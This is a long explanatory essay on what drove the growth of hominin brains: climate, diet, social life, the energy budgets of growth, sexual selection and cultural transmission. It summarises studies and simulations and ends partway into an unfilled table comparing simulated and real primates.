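Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared 166 brain volumes with reconstructed climates. The skulls came from *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and other large-brained hominins of the last million years. The researchers estimated the temperature, rainfall and plant growth where and when each individual lived, and how much these had varied over 10,000 years. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, allowing for uncertain dates and keeping only one skull from any given place and time.

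Brains were larger where long-term rainfall had been steadier, the opposite of what variability selection predicts. Including rainfall variability improved predictions of brain size in 78 percent of the repeated analyses, but it explained only about 5 percent of the variation. Differences between the three groups of hominins explained 47 percent. Will and colleagues suggest that populations with large brains, which need a lot of energy, were more likely to die out where the food supply was unreliable.

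The same results include some evidence linking hunting to intelligence. Among hominins other than Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, brains were larger where plants grew less. Such places include open grasslands with many large grazing animals, so Will and colleagues suggest that hunting these animals went with greater intelligence. Plant growth accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in brain size within this group, although the estimate ranged from 4 to 31 percent. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* showed no such pattern.

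The test is weak evidence against variability selection as an explanation of the whole increase. Simulations showed that the data had little power to detect effects of long-term variability, and the size of an effect that reaches significance in such data is often overestimated. The analysis also allowed each group its own average brain size, so any growth that climate caused as one group evolved into another would count as a difference between groups, not as an effect of climate. It also excludes the period before a million years ago, including the growth in early *Homo erectus*.

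Bailey and Geary, by contrast, had found that past climate variability helped predict larger brains. The two studies used different measures of climate. Will and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying largely on global averages, which cannot show the weather at a particular site. Püschel and colleagues say future versions of their analysis of growth within species could include climate, among other variables. That would test more directly whether climate changed the pace of growth.

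### Diet and companions in living primates

Living primates provide much larger samples than fossils. If finding food favours intelligence, species with more demanding diets should have larger brains for their body size. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested whether diet or social life predicted brain size in 144 species, and found that only diet did. According to KPBS (2017), fruit eaters had about 25 percent more brain tissue than leaf eaters after the researchers allowed for body size and shared ancestry. They left humans out of the comparison.

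DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that the work began with two conflicting findings. One earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another had found them in species where several males and females live and mate together. Both findings were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. In a larger sample of species, neither mating system nor group size predicted brain size. DeCasien suggests two reasons why eating fruit might be linked to larger brains. Fruit is scattered in clumps, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may require more thought. It also provides more energy than leaves, and that energy could support a larger brain even if finding fruit required no extra intelligence.

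Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, checked how far such results depend on the data by analysing two datasets, each covering about a hundred species. In both full datasets, species with larger home ranges had larger brains, and in one, so did species active by day. When the researchers restricted both datasets to the same species and used the same brain measurements, diet was the significant predictor of brain size in one and home range in the other.

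Dunbar's original link between brains and group size was weak in these larger samples. It reappeared when Powell and colleagues used only the species in the older, smaller collection of brain measurements that much of the earlier evidence relied on. Body size alone explained 77 percent of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73 percent in the other. Adding all five ecological and social variables raised these figures only to 80 and 75 percent.

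Comparisons between species are difficult partly because they use one number to describe a whole species. In a single study population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals, and estimates of home range differ about a hundredfold across baboon populations. Measuring only whole-brain size can also obscure changes inside the brain. Primates active by day have larger visual areas but smaller areas for smell, and these differences partly cancel out in the total.

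In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues objected to the usual statistical method because it assumes that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. They reconstructed past diets and mating systems along the primate family tree and allowed time for brain size to adapt. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size.

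Eating leaves was associated with smaller brains. For species in which several males and females mate together, the model predicts that a leaf-eating lineage would end up with a brain about half the size of one that did not eat leaves after 73 million years, the age of the whole tree. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the effect. The effect was clearer for a change from males ranging alone over several females' territories to groups of several males and females, which predicted a threefold difference in brain size over the same period. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which came from lemurs and their relatives. Whether social life seems to matter therefore depends on whether researchers measure group size or the kind of relationships.

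Grabowski and colleagues think leaf eating may have reduced brain size, rather than fruit eating increasing it. Leaves are hard to digest, so leaf eaters need a large gut, which uses energy that could otherwise go to the brain. If they are right, the comparison does not show that eating fruit requires intelligence.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Why big brains?*, every best-fitting primate model includes diet, and there is also some support for sociality. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life tends to predict absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet predicts brain size relative to the body. Using different measures may explain some of the disagreement, but Powell and colleagues recovered the link between brain size and group size by changing which species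 they included, while keeping the same measure of brain size.

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, tries to combine the two explanations. In this account, larger groups favour larger brains, but brains can become much larger only in species that turn to a more fruit-based diet. Powell and colleagues had already objected that if diet mainly supplies energy, it should predict brain size better than home range does, and they did not find this. The objection is only a modest one, because diet and ranging are closely linked and the results depend heavily on the data.

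#### Why living species cannot show the time course

These comparisons cannot show whether selection changed within one lineage. Suppose a fruit-eating species and a leaf-eating species split from a common ancestor 10 million years ago, and the fruit eater's brain is now 25 percent larger. The fruit eater's brain might have grown steadily the whole time, grown only in the first million years, or stayed the same size while the leaf eater's brain shrank. All three histories would produce the same correlation today. Grabowski and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own results, which show how trends differ between ways of life but not whether brains were growing or shrinking overall.

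Selection might fade as brain size approaches a new optimum. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that after a change in diet or mating system, the relative brain size of monkeys in the Americas moves halfway to its new optimum in about 1.3 million years, although the data also allow a much longer time. In their model, selection weakens in proportion to the distance left. If hominins had responded at the same rate to a single change in diet, selection would have fallen to half its initial strength after 1.3 million years and to a quarter after 2.6 million.

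The tripling of human brain size is another reason for caution. If one change of diet makes brains 25 percent larger, tripling would take about five such changes. Humans may have adopted several new diets, each harder to obtain than the last, but comparing living fruit eaters with leaf eaters cannot show that they did.

### The energy budget of a growing brain

González-Forero and Gardner tried to get beyond correlation by calculating what size of brain would evolve under different demands. Their model follows a female from birth. The energy she uses at rest is:

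*B* = *K* × *e* × *m*^*b*

Here *m* is her body mass, *K* and *b* are constants, and *e* is her efficiency at getting energy, which depends on her skills. Part of this energy keeps her existing tissues alive, and she divides what remains between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, and better skills can bring in more energy. While she is young, food from her mother makes up part of any shortfall.

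Genes control how she divides the energy at each age. In each run of the model, González-Forero and Gardner searched for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant could improve on, judged by its expected number of offspring. They then compared the adult brain and body with those of real hominins. The females use their skills in four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | Who takes part | What determines the difficulty |
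|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual against nature | A fixed environment |
| Cooperative | Two partners against nature | A fixed environment |
| Competition between individuals | One individual against another | The rival's skill |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | The other pair's skills |

González-Forero and Gardner's model best matched *Homo sapiens* when the challenges were 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kilograms for women. González-Forero and Gardner conclude that ecological challenges drove the growth of the human brain, and that complex social life may have resulted from that growth.

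#### Why company makes brains smaller

Cooperation reduces brain size in the model because partners can rely on each other's skills. In the version that fits *Homo sapiens*, joint skill is the geometric mean of the partners' skills. If both have 4 units and one gains a fifth, their joint skill rises only from 4 to about 4.5. The individual who grew the larger brain supplies all the extra energy it needs but gets about half the improvement. González-Forero and Gardner note that naked mole rats, the most cooperative breeders among mole rats, also have the smallest relative brain size. Across mammals, however, larger brains are associated with more help in raising young, a form of cooperation the model leaves out.

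Competition can reduce brain size for a different reason. Equally skilled rivals each succeed half the time, however clever they are. If the whole population becomes more skilled, nobody gets more food, but everyone has a larger brain to feed. Less energy is left for growth, so bodies become smaller too. With moderately frequent competition, the model sometimes reaches a point where growing a brain is no longer worth the energy. In other runs, brain size keeps rising and falling. Competition between groups also lets partners rely on each other.

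These effects depend on how quickly the benefits of skill diminish. In one version of the model, competence is a power of skill, *C* = *x*^*g*, and the proportional gain in success from an extra unit of skill is *g*(1 − *s*)/*x*. At the same rate of success, an individual with four times as much skill gains only a quarter as much from the next unit. The exponential version leaves out the division by *x*, so returns diminish more slowly. Brains and bodies of human size evolved only in this version. With these slower diminishing returns, competition between individuals made brains larger but bodies too small to match ours.

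The model's finding against social competition is less certain than its precise percentages make it seem. González-Forero and Gardner chose nine of the model's values, within a plausible range, so that ecological challenges alone would reproduce human growth well. With those values, ecological challenges alone produce a Neanderthal-sized brain when returns diminish slowly, and adding some cooperation reduces it to the size of ours. Other reasonable values might have favoured a different mixture of challenges.

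Rivals in the model also compete only for energy. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, males compete for matings, and a winner's extra offspring can outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain even if the population gets no more food. The all-female model cannot test this possibility because skill affects fertility in it only through energy. It also pairs mutants with unrelated partners, so it leaves out the benefit of helping relatives who share the same genes.

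Selection is not constant in the model either. Each run ends at a growth pattern that no mutant can beat, where selection no longer favours a larger or smaller brain. To reproduce the species of *Homo*, González-Forero and Gardner had to change the mixture of challenges or the returns on skill. The share of ecological challenges tends to rise from early to late *Homo*. In the model, the steep increase in relative brain size between early African *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* comes from a switch to returns that diminish more slowly. If that switch happened, it would have started a new burst of selection, which faded as brains approached their new best size. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people may have caused the switch by allowing young foragers to keep gaining useful skills for longer.

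## Choosing mates for intelligence

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, skill raises fertility only by bringing in energy. A clever hominin might also have left more offspring because potential mates liked cleverness. This would be sexual selection, which Darwin proposed to explain traits such as the peacock's tail that hinder survival but attract mates. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, argues that language, art and humour evolved partly as courtship displays. How such selection would have changed over time depends on what maintained the preference for cleverness.

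### How a preference can run away

Fisher (1930), in *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection*, explained how a preference and the trait it favours could reinforce each other. Suppose some females prefer long-tailed males, and both the preference and the tail are heritable. The offspring of these matings tend to inherit both genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for preferring them from their mothers. When long-tailed males father more offspring, the preference therefore spreads too, which gives long tails a still greater advantage.

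Lande put this into equations in 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, summarise his basic model, in which only males show the trait and being choosy costs females nothing:

change in trait = ½*V*β

change in preference = ½*C*β

*V*, β and *C* mean the same as in the equations for brains and bodies. Here β covers both mating and survival, and *C* links the trait to the preference. The factors of one half appear because selection acts only on fathers. For each unit the trait changes, the preference changes by *C*/*V*.

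That ratio determines whether the process speeds up. Suppose each unit of preference adds 0.1 to the gradient, and each unit of tail subtracts 0.03 by making survival harder. If *C*/*V* is 0.4, an extra unit of tail brings 0.4 units of preference, which add 0.04. The gradient steepens as tails lengthen, and the process runs away. If *C*/*V* is 0.2, the extra preference adds only 0.02, so the gradient shrinks and tails settle at a length where the gain in matings balances the loss in survival. Mead and Arnold think this stable outcome may be more common in nature because it needs less extreme genetic values.

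Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model is simpler, with one gene for the trait and one for the preference. The genetic link also forms in this model, but Mead and Arnold point out that two-gene models cannot produce a runaway trait.

Fisher expected a runaway trait to grow exponentially, at a speed proportional to its existing development. Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* quotes him on two checks to this growth. Ornamented males may die so often that their losses cancel their success with females, or so few males may survive that being preferred no longer brings much advantage. *Fishing for alleles frequently* reproduces a passage in which Fisher says he thought the stable period afterwards would last far longer than the growth, so that extreme plumage came from "sudden spurts of change". Selection on the trait would start weak, rise steeply and then fall to nothing.

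Choosiness can also have drawbacks, such as time spent searching for a mate. In some models, selection against choosy females then removes both the preference and the ornament. Later models allow other outcomes, including endless cycles in which the ornament grows and shrinks.

A single runaway does not fit the hominin fossils well. If brain size began a hundredth of a standard deviation above its old level and this excess grew by 1 percent per generation, it would reach the 11 standard deviations seen in the fossil record in about 700 generations, or less than 18,000 years. Stretching the same curve over 3 million years would put half of the growth in the last 300,000. But early African *Homo erectus* had already passed the halfway point on a proportional scale, about 770 cubic centimetres, more than 1.5 million years ago. Several runaways with pauses between them would fit better, though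 Gingerich's two growth phases lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years, which is slow for a runaway.

### Miller's runaway brain

In 1993 Miller proposed that runaway selection had enlarged the human brain. If hominin females happened to develop a preference for creative intelligence, creative males would have had more partners, and their offspring would have inherited both the creativity and the preference. Because chance determines which trait runaway selection exaggerates, this could also explain why other apes did not evolve such large brains.

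Miller later rejected the idea because men's and women's minds are too similar. Just as peacocks have huge tails and peahens do not, runaway selection should have given men three-pound brains and left women with one-pound brains like those of other apes, according to book excerptise's reading notes on *The Mating Mind*. But men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres, or 8 percent, larger after allowing for body size, and Miller found no apparent sex difference in general intelligence.

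This objection is weaker than it looks, because men and women share most of the genes that build brains. Suppose the covariance between brain size in the two sexes is 95 percent of the variance within each. If selection acted only on men and tripled their brain size, women's brains would grow 2.84-fold, and men's would end up 6 percent larger than women's. If the covariance were 80 percent of the variance, men's would end up 25 percent larger. Lande and Arnold (1985) modelled mate preferences and sex differences evolving together. Mead and Arnold report that runaway sexual selection is possible in every scenario that theorists had modelled.

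However, if large brains had only drawbacks for women, selection would have favoured genes that enlarged brains in men alone. Fisher noted that a trait that first appears equally in both sexes can later become confined to one, for instance through changes in how hormones control it. Two million years was plenty of time for that. The similarity of the sexes therefore suggests that women also benefited from larger brains, whether or not through courtship.

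Miller accepts that runaway selection could not have started if our ancestors had been perfectly monogamous. He infers from men's greater height and weight that some males had several mates, but this mating pattern would have allowed less runaway selection than that of peacocks does.

### Wit as a sign of good genes

Miller's later theory treats intelligence as a fitness indicator, a trait that advertises the quality of its owner's genes. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, and he estimates that about half of all human genes affect the growth of the brain. Miller (2001) writes in *The mating mind*, "The more complicated the brain, the easier it is to mess up." On this theory, someone who picks a witty partner will, on average, have children with fewer harmful mutations.

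A courtship display works only if it is hard to fake. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that displays that burden an animal are reliable because weak individuals cannot manage them, as a sick peacock cannot grow a large tail. Miller thinks art, music and humour work this way, but that intelligence probably reveals genetic quality more directly and need not be wasteful.

This version allows both sexes to choose. People compete for the best partner who will accept them, so those with the most impressive displays pair off with each other, a process Miller calls fitness matching. Even under strict lifelong monogamy, where nobody gains extra partners, these couples' children inherit fewer harmful mutations and survive better. Selection then favours the same displays in men and women, which removes the problem that led Miller to abandon runaway selection.

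Indicator selection can be steadier than runaway selection because choosers compare the available suitors with each other. If every woman chose the most intelligent of three random men, the chosen men would average 0.85 standard deviations above the male average, however intelligent the population was. Only relative intelligence would matter, as in an arms race between rivals. New mutations would maintain these differences between men. Miller cites an estimate of at least 1.6 new harmful mutations per person per generation. The net selection gradient on brain size would then stay roughly constant until the drawbacks of a larger brain became significant.

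But selection would have been that steady only if choosers cared about intelligence to the same degree, and judged it equally well, throughout. Darwin thought that cleverer animals would make more discriminating choices, and Miller adds that language revealed beliefs, memories and plans that no dance could. He estimates that each partner in a typical hominin couple spoke about a million words before they conceived a child. He thinks feedback between mate choice, language and creative intelligence was probably the main driver of human mental evolution. If he is right, selection for intelligence would have risen sharply once hominins could talk, but he makes very few claims about dates.

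Indicator selection also can't be cleanly separated from runaway selection. Mead and Arnold argue that any heritable preference for a heritable indicator will also create the genetic link that Fisher described, so the two processes probably work together. They also report an argument that good genes give only weak support to a preference, because the benefit depends on two links, one between the preference and the ornament and one between the ornament and the offspring's overall fitness. If both are weak, a small disadvantage of being choosy could outweigh the benefit. A preference for clever mates would be easier to maintain if they also brought home more food or looked after children better, but it would then depend on the practical uses of intelligence.

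### What people look for in a partner

Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, cite surveys in which people in every culture studied value intelligence in a mate. Such surveys show that the preference is widespread, but not how much it affects whom people actually choose. Miller also reports that kindness, not intelligence, ranked first across the 37 cultures in David Buss's survey.

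Couples resemble each other in intelligence, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Miller and Penke think this is because both sexes want the cleverest partner they can get and settle for someone of similar standing. But people also meet partners at school and work, among others of similar education, which would produce some of this resemblance even if nobody preferred clever partners.

Even a real preference for intelligent partners need not raise average intelligence. If everyone marries and all couples raise equally many children, matching by intelligence leaves the selection gradient at zero. However, it increases heritable variation, because genes for high intelligence end up together in the same families. With a correlation between partners of 0.35 and a heritability of 0.7, the standard formula implies that *V* eventually increases by about a third. Any other selection for intelligence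 would then raise the average faster, even at the same strength.

Miller also argues from vocabulary. He says adults know about 60,000 words, whereas the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified language invented in the 1920s, are enough for ordinary trade, work and warnings. He concludes that most words serve to show off. But a vocabulary of 60,000 words depends heavily on books and schooling, which Ice Age people did not have. People with good memories would also pick up rare words even if doing so did not attract mates. The comparison shows that human language ability exceeds some everyday needs, but not that mate choice produced the excess.

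### What variation in living brains can show

Miller and Penke looked for traces of past selection in how much brain size varies today. They calculated the coefficient of additive genetic variance, which expresses the inherited spread of a trait as a percentage of its average:

coefficient = 100 × (standard deviation / mean) × √*h*²

Brain scans of 2,717 adults gave an average brain volume of 1,261 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 104, or 8.2 percent of the average. Eight studies of twins and other relatives gave an average heritability of 0.89. Multiplying the standard deviation by the square root of the heritability, 0.94, gives a genetic standard deviation of 7.8 percent of the average volume.

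Evolutionary geneticists often read a high coefficient as a sign of recent directional selection, which favours more of a trait, and a low one as a sign of stabilising selection, which favours the average. Miller and Penke compared the brain with other traits:

| Trait | Inherited variation (percent of average) |
|---|---|
| Animal sexual ornaments under directional selection (median) | 9.9 |
| Animal sexual traits under stabilising selection (median) | 2.8 |
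| Human brain volume | 7.8 |
| Human lung volume | about 10 |
| Human body weight | 15–25 |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | 27 |

The brain's figure of 7.8 is similar to those for ornaments, but most of the ornaments were measured as lengths, and volumes vary about three times as much as lengths because a volume is the product of three dimensions. Dividing 7.8 by three gives 2.6, close to the figure for traits under stabilising selection. The brain also varies less than any other human organ volume Miller and Penke could find. They concluded that it had been under strong recent stabilising selection, perhaps because babies with very large heads often died at birth. This result fitted poorly with Miller's own theory and with most others.

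Miller and Penke's sample probably makes the coefficient too low, since most of the volunteers were of European descent and lived near medical schools. A more basic limitation is that the 7.8 percent measures *V*, the variation available to selection, not β, the strength of selection. Mutation, choice of similar partners and the way brains develop also affect *V*. Miller and Penke acknowledge that such coefficients may be less informative about selection than most geneticists believe.

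The coefficient is also little evidence about the period when brains were growing. Hawks found that brain size fell over the last 10,000 years, and others think it has been stable since our species appeared. Either way, variation has had at least 400 generations to adjust since selection stopped enlarging brains. The earlier growth may not have noticeably affected variation anyway, because the average selection needed to triple brain size was too weak to change the amount of variation much.

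The figure can improve the estimate of that average. The earlier calculation assumed a standard deviation of 10 percent and a heritability of 0.5, which together imply an inherited spread of 7.1 percent. With 7.8 percent instead, the average selection gradient needed to triple brain size falls from 0.0018 to 0.0015. This still assumes that variation stayed the same for 3 million years.

Stabilising selection on brain size does not rule out directional selection for intelligence either. Across 15 studies, the correlation between brain size and measured intelligence averaged about 0.42, so brain size accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in measured intelligence. Mates could have favoured quicker or better-connected brains while difficult births kept heads from getting larger. Miller and Penke took a similar view and suggested that brain size is a poor guide to the genetics of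 intelligence.

### Rewards beyond practical use

A small amount of mate choice could have produced the average selection that hominin brain growth required. If one woman in a thousand chose the cleverest of three men, and the others ignored intelligence, the selection differential on brain size would be about 0.00017 standard deviations per generation, close to the long-term average of 0.00018. This assumes a correlation of 0.4 between cleverness and brain size, and selection only on fathers. Mate choice would have had to be stronger than this to overcome the drawbacks of a larger brain, but it could have been much stronger.

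Mate choice can also reward an improvement far more than its practical usefulness would. A slightly better storyteller might find only 0.1 percent more food but win 5 percent more matings, because listeners prefer the best storyteller available, even if the lead is small. Miller compares sexual selection to venture capital, which supports an innovation before it earns anything. Mate choice could therefore explain why brains grew between 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, when the number of steps in toolmaking barely changed.

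Mating rewards for intelligence can hide falling cognitive returns, which is a problem for the argument about self-improving minds. If good mutations became rarer while mates became more responsive to small differences, intelligence could keep increasing at the same pace. Yudkowsky concedes that competition may have inflated the fitness advantage of small cognitive improvements in this way.

Mates may also favour different mental abilities from those that solve practical problems. Miller suggests that courtship could favour attractive fantasies over accurate beliefs, provided that inventing the fantasies takes intelligence. Selection for wit might then have been strong while selection for sound reasoning about food, tools or weather stayed weak. Researchers could not tell these two kinds of selection apart from skull volume.

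## Culture and the value of learning

Culture, in the sense biologists use, consists of the skills and habits that animals learn from one another. A better way of digging up tubers, for example, can benefit everyone who copies it. Culture can reinforce selection for intelligence, because good learners gain more when there is more to learn. If that happened in hominins, selection on their brains would have strengthened as their culture grew.

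### From milk bottles to cultural drive

In 1983 the biologists Jeff Wyles, Joseph Kunkel and Allan Wilson proposed that large-brained animals evolve faster because they invent new habits and copy them. Their example, which Lefebvre (2013) retells in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, was the British birds that learned to open milk bottles. Birds can digest the fat in milk but not the carbohydrates. A mutation that let a bird digest both would be useless in most populations but would spread easily among bottle-openers, so the habit creates selection that did not exist before.

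This claim was about evolution in general, and it has only slight support. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution* tested it on the beaks of 645 bird species. Some beak features evolved faster in birds with larger brains, but brain size never explained more than a few percent of the variation, and brain size relative to body size had little effect.

Wilson later suggested that the process could feed on itself, in what he called an "autocatalytic process mediated by the brain", a phrase that *Cephalopod Behavior* quotes. The biologist Kevin Laland developed this into the present cultural drive hypothesis, which concerns selection on learning itself. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, set out its logic, which runs roughly as follows:

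1. A hominin invents a useful skill, such as cracking bones for marrow.
2. Companions copy it. Those who copy well eat better and leave more offspring, so genes for good copying spread.
3. The next generation copies better and loses fewer skills, so the stock of skills grows.
4. With more skills to learn, good copying brings a larger advantage, and selection for it strengthens.

Suppose each skill raises fitness by 1 percent, and a slightly better learner picks up an extra tenth of the skills available. In a group with 10 skills, the better learner gains one extra skill and 1 percent in fitness. In a group with 50 skills, the better learner gains five extra skills and 5 percent in fitness. The selection gradient on learning is five times as steep, although no single skill has become more useful. Clever companions are a benefit here because others can learn from them, whereas in an arms race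 they are a threat.

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues propose a broader idea, that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal copied it or worked it out alone. This covers solitary animals and does not imply a runaway, because a brain might grow only until more knowledge no longer made up for the extra food a larger brain needed. They think a runaway did happen in humans, and they call this the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis. Culture is cumulative when people keep improving on what they copied, until nobody could have invented the result alone.

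### How accurate copying keeps skills alive

A skill passed down a single chain of learners soon disappears. If each learner succeeds with probability *p*, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting the inventor, so halving the failure rate doubles this average. The skill reaches an average of 10 people when copying succeeds 90 percent of the time, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

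*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) reports that even 90 percent accuracy is rare in humans and rarer in other animals. Songbirds get 15 to 25 percent of their song wrong in each generation, despite having several tutors. If every learner copies one randomly chosen adult, even a useful skill normally dies out. At 90 percent accuracy, a skill would have to lengthen the lives of those who have it by more than 11 percent to persist.

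Skills last much longer if learners can try again with someone else. Suppose each learner makes *n* attempts, each with a different adult. In a large population, the share that knows the skill, *x*, settles where:

*x* = 1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*

The skill survives only if *p* × *n* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that an attempt to learn it succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts each learner gets. With two attempts, each must succeed more than half the time. With ten, a success rate of 23 percent is enough to keep the skill in 90 percent of the population. Companions who tolerate more attempts can therefore preserve a culture as effectively as clever learners can.

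The same formula gives the advantage of copying slightly better than everyone else. This table assumes two attempts per learner. The last column shows how many percentage points each extra percentage point of success per attempt adds to a learner's chance of acquiring the skill.

| Success per attempt | Share of population with the skill | Better copier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 15% | 0.27 |
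| 60% | 56% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.47 |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 0.10 |

As a skill spreads, better copying at first becomes more valuable, because there are more people to copy. It later becomes less valuable, because nearly everyone learns the skill anyway. With a fixed set of skills, selection for better copying would therefore rise and then fall. It can keep rising only if the number of skills grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking advantage from each one.

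In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated how such a stock of skills grows. Each culture began with two of ten possible basic skills. At every step, the population invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Lewis and Laland treated the rate of loss as a stand-in for poor copying. After 5,000 steps, the rate of loss accounted for 75 percent of the variation in how rich and complex the cultures were. The rate of combining skills accounted for 30 percent, and the rate of inventing skills from scratch had no significant effect.

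Cultures became cumulative only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, with a large jump as their share fell from 50 to 40 percent. That threshold is partly built into the simulation, because each step adds or removes one skill, so the stock can grow steadily only if additions outnumber losses. The importance of loss is better supported, because loss remained the strongest influence when Lewis and Laland varied all the rates independently.

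They also considered what happens if events come faster as the culture grows, because there are more skills to work with. The number of skills grew exponentially in a culture that relied on modifying and combining them, but levelled off in one that relied more on new inventions. The simulation doesn't include brains, but if hominin culture grew exponentially, the advantage of being a good learner could have kept increasing for a very long time.

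Experiments support the emphasis on accurate copying. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made paper aeroplanes, hand axes or baskets and passed on what they had learned. Improvements were more likely to build up when people could teach or talk to the next person.

### Why a cultural take-off is rare

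Muthukrishna and colleagues put brains and knowledge into the same simulation. Each individual inherits a brain size, a tendency to copy instead of learning alone, a tendency to copy adults other than the parent, and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults. Knowledge cannot exceed brain size. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, none of whom copy, and each generation goes through four stages:

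1. Parents produce offspring with similar traits. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and knowledgeable individuals may have more offspring.
2. The young learn from their parent or alone, and may then learn more, either alone or from another adult.
3. One in ten moves to another group.
4. Some die before reproducing. The risk rises with the square of brain size and falls with knowledge. A brain of size 50 with no knowledge in it brings a 25 percent risk of death, and one of size 100 is always fatal.

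Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. Few simulated populations got that far. Four conditions made it more likely:

| Condition | What favoured a take-off | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high | Knowledge has to survive long enough to build up |
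| Ability to learn alone | Good, but not too good | Someone has to discover things worth copying, but copying must still be the better way to learn |
| Effect of knowledge on survival | Large | Knowledge has to make up for the disadvantages of a larger brain |
| Extra offspring for the knowledgeable | A few | Strong competition removes the variation that copying needs to evolve |

The main obstacle is getting started, because copying is useless when nobody knows much. Even when the simulation began with a population of copiers, individuals who learned alone soon took over, and copying returned only after they had built up some knowledge. When it began with copiers, a take-off was possible under many conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. When it began more realistically, with no copiers, accuracy had to be close to 100 percent. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they deliberately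 made the simulation hard for copiers, so the true threshold is probably lower.

The result on competition complicates the idea that rivalry or mate choice drove the process, because strong selection for knowledge can produce less of it in the long run. When knowledge brought many extra offspring, brains grew at first, but they filled up through learning alone, and the populations often went extinct. Much weaker competition was more likely to lead to cumulative culture.

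Each run of the simulation lasted 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years. In nearly all of them, brain size had roughly stabilized by the end. The simulation thus combines feedback with an eventual limit, and its published results give more information about final brain size than about how selection changed during the runs.

### When the feedback fails

Markov and Markov asked how the result depends on what animals learn. In their simulation, individuals live in groups that share a fixed supply of food. They can learn skills that improve hunting and bring food to the whole group, tricks for taking a larger share of that food, and useless habits such as wasteful rituals. Each of these takes up memory, more memory requires a larger brain, and parents need more food to raise a larger-brained child.

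In the simplest version of the model, everyone belongs to one group, the only useful skills are tricks, and copying always works if the learner has room in memory. After a quiet phase like the one in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, brains and culture grow together. Then brains stop growing and begin to shrink, while the tricks keep improving. Markov and Markov give two reasons. A large memory takes so long to fill that part of it stays empty for much of a learner's life. Simple skills also spread faster than complex ones, because they fit into whatever memory a learner has left. The culture gradually fills with simple, efficient skills that need less brain.

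In another version, accurate copying had to evolve too, and it required a great deal of brain tissue. Whether a runaway began depended on the skills available and on how strongly groups competed for food:

| Useful skills available | One group, no competition | Moderate competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks only | Runaway | Runaway in about half of runs | No runaway |
| Hunting only | No runaway | Runaway | Runaway |
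| Both | Runaway | Runaway | Runaway |

Without competition between groups, hunting skills fail to start runaway growth in brain size because good hunters feed everyone, including those who never learned to hunt. The hunter's parents have to feed a larger brain, but the hunter gets no more food than anyone else. Tricks fail when competition between groups is strong because they do not help the group get food, and the larger brains they require slow its reproduction. Useless habits never started runaway growth, though they spread once something else had enlarged the brain.

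Brains grew larger when accurate copying required extra brain tissue than when it did not. Copying accuracy helped equally with simple and complex skills, so the culture drifted less towards simple ones. Markov and Markov suggest that language worked in this way, making complicated ideas easier to pass on but requiring more brain tissue.

Longer lives also had a strong effect. When the average lifespan rose from 27 to 52 years, individuals knew about 36 skills instead of 16, and brains grew larger. Tripling the population also helped, but tripling the rate of invention slightly reduced brain size. This fits Lewis and Laland's finding that keeping skills matters more than inventing them. If culture lengthened hominin lives, it would have added a second feedback.

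These simulations are better evidence about which conditions matter than about timing. Markov and Markov chose high mutation rates and very useful skills so that evolution would finish within 70,000 simulated years. They also left out cumulative culture, since simulated individuals cannot improve or combine skills. Cultural progress therefore slows down in the simulations, whereas it speeds up in the archaeological record. This omission may also partly explain why selection for larger brains fades in the simulations. González-Forero argues more generally that models of brain evolution often identify factors that favour larger brains without checking whether the result would be a brain of human size.

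### Copying and brain size in living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues compared the species that evolved in their simulation with real primates. The table gives correlations with brain size, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Trait | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
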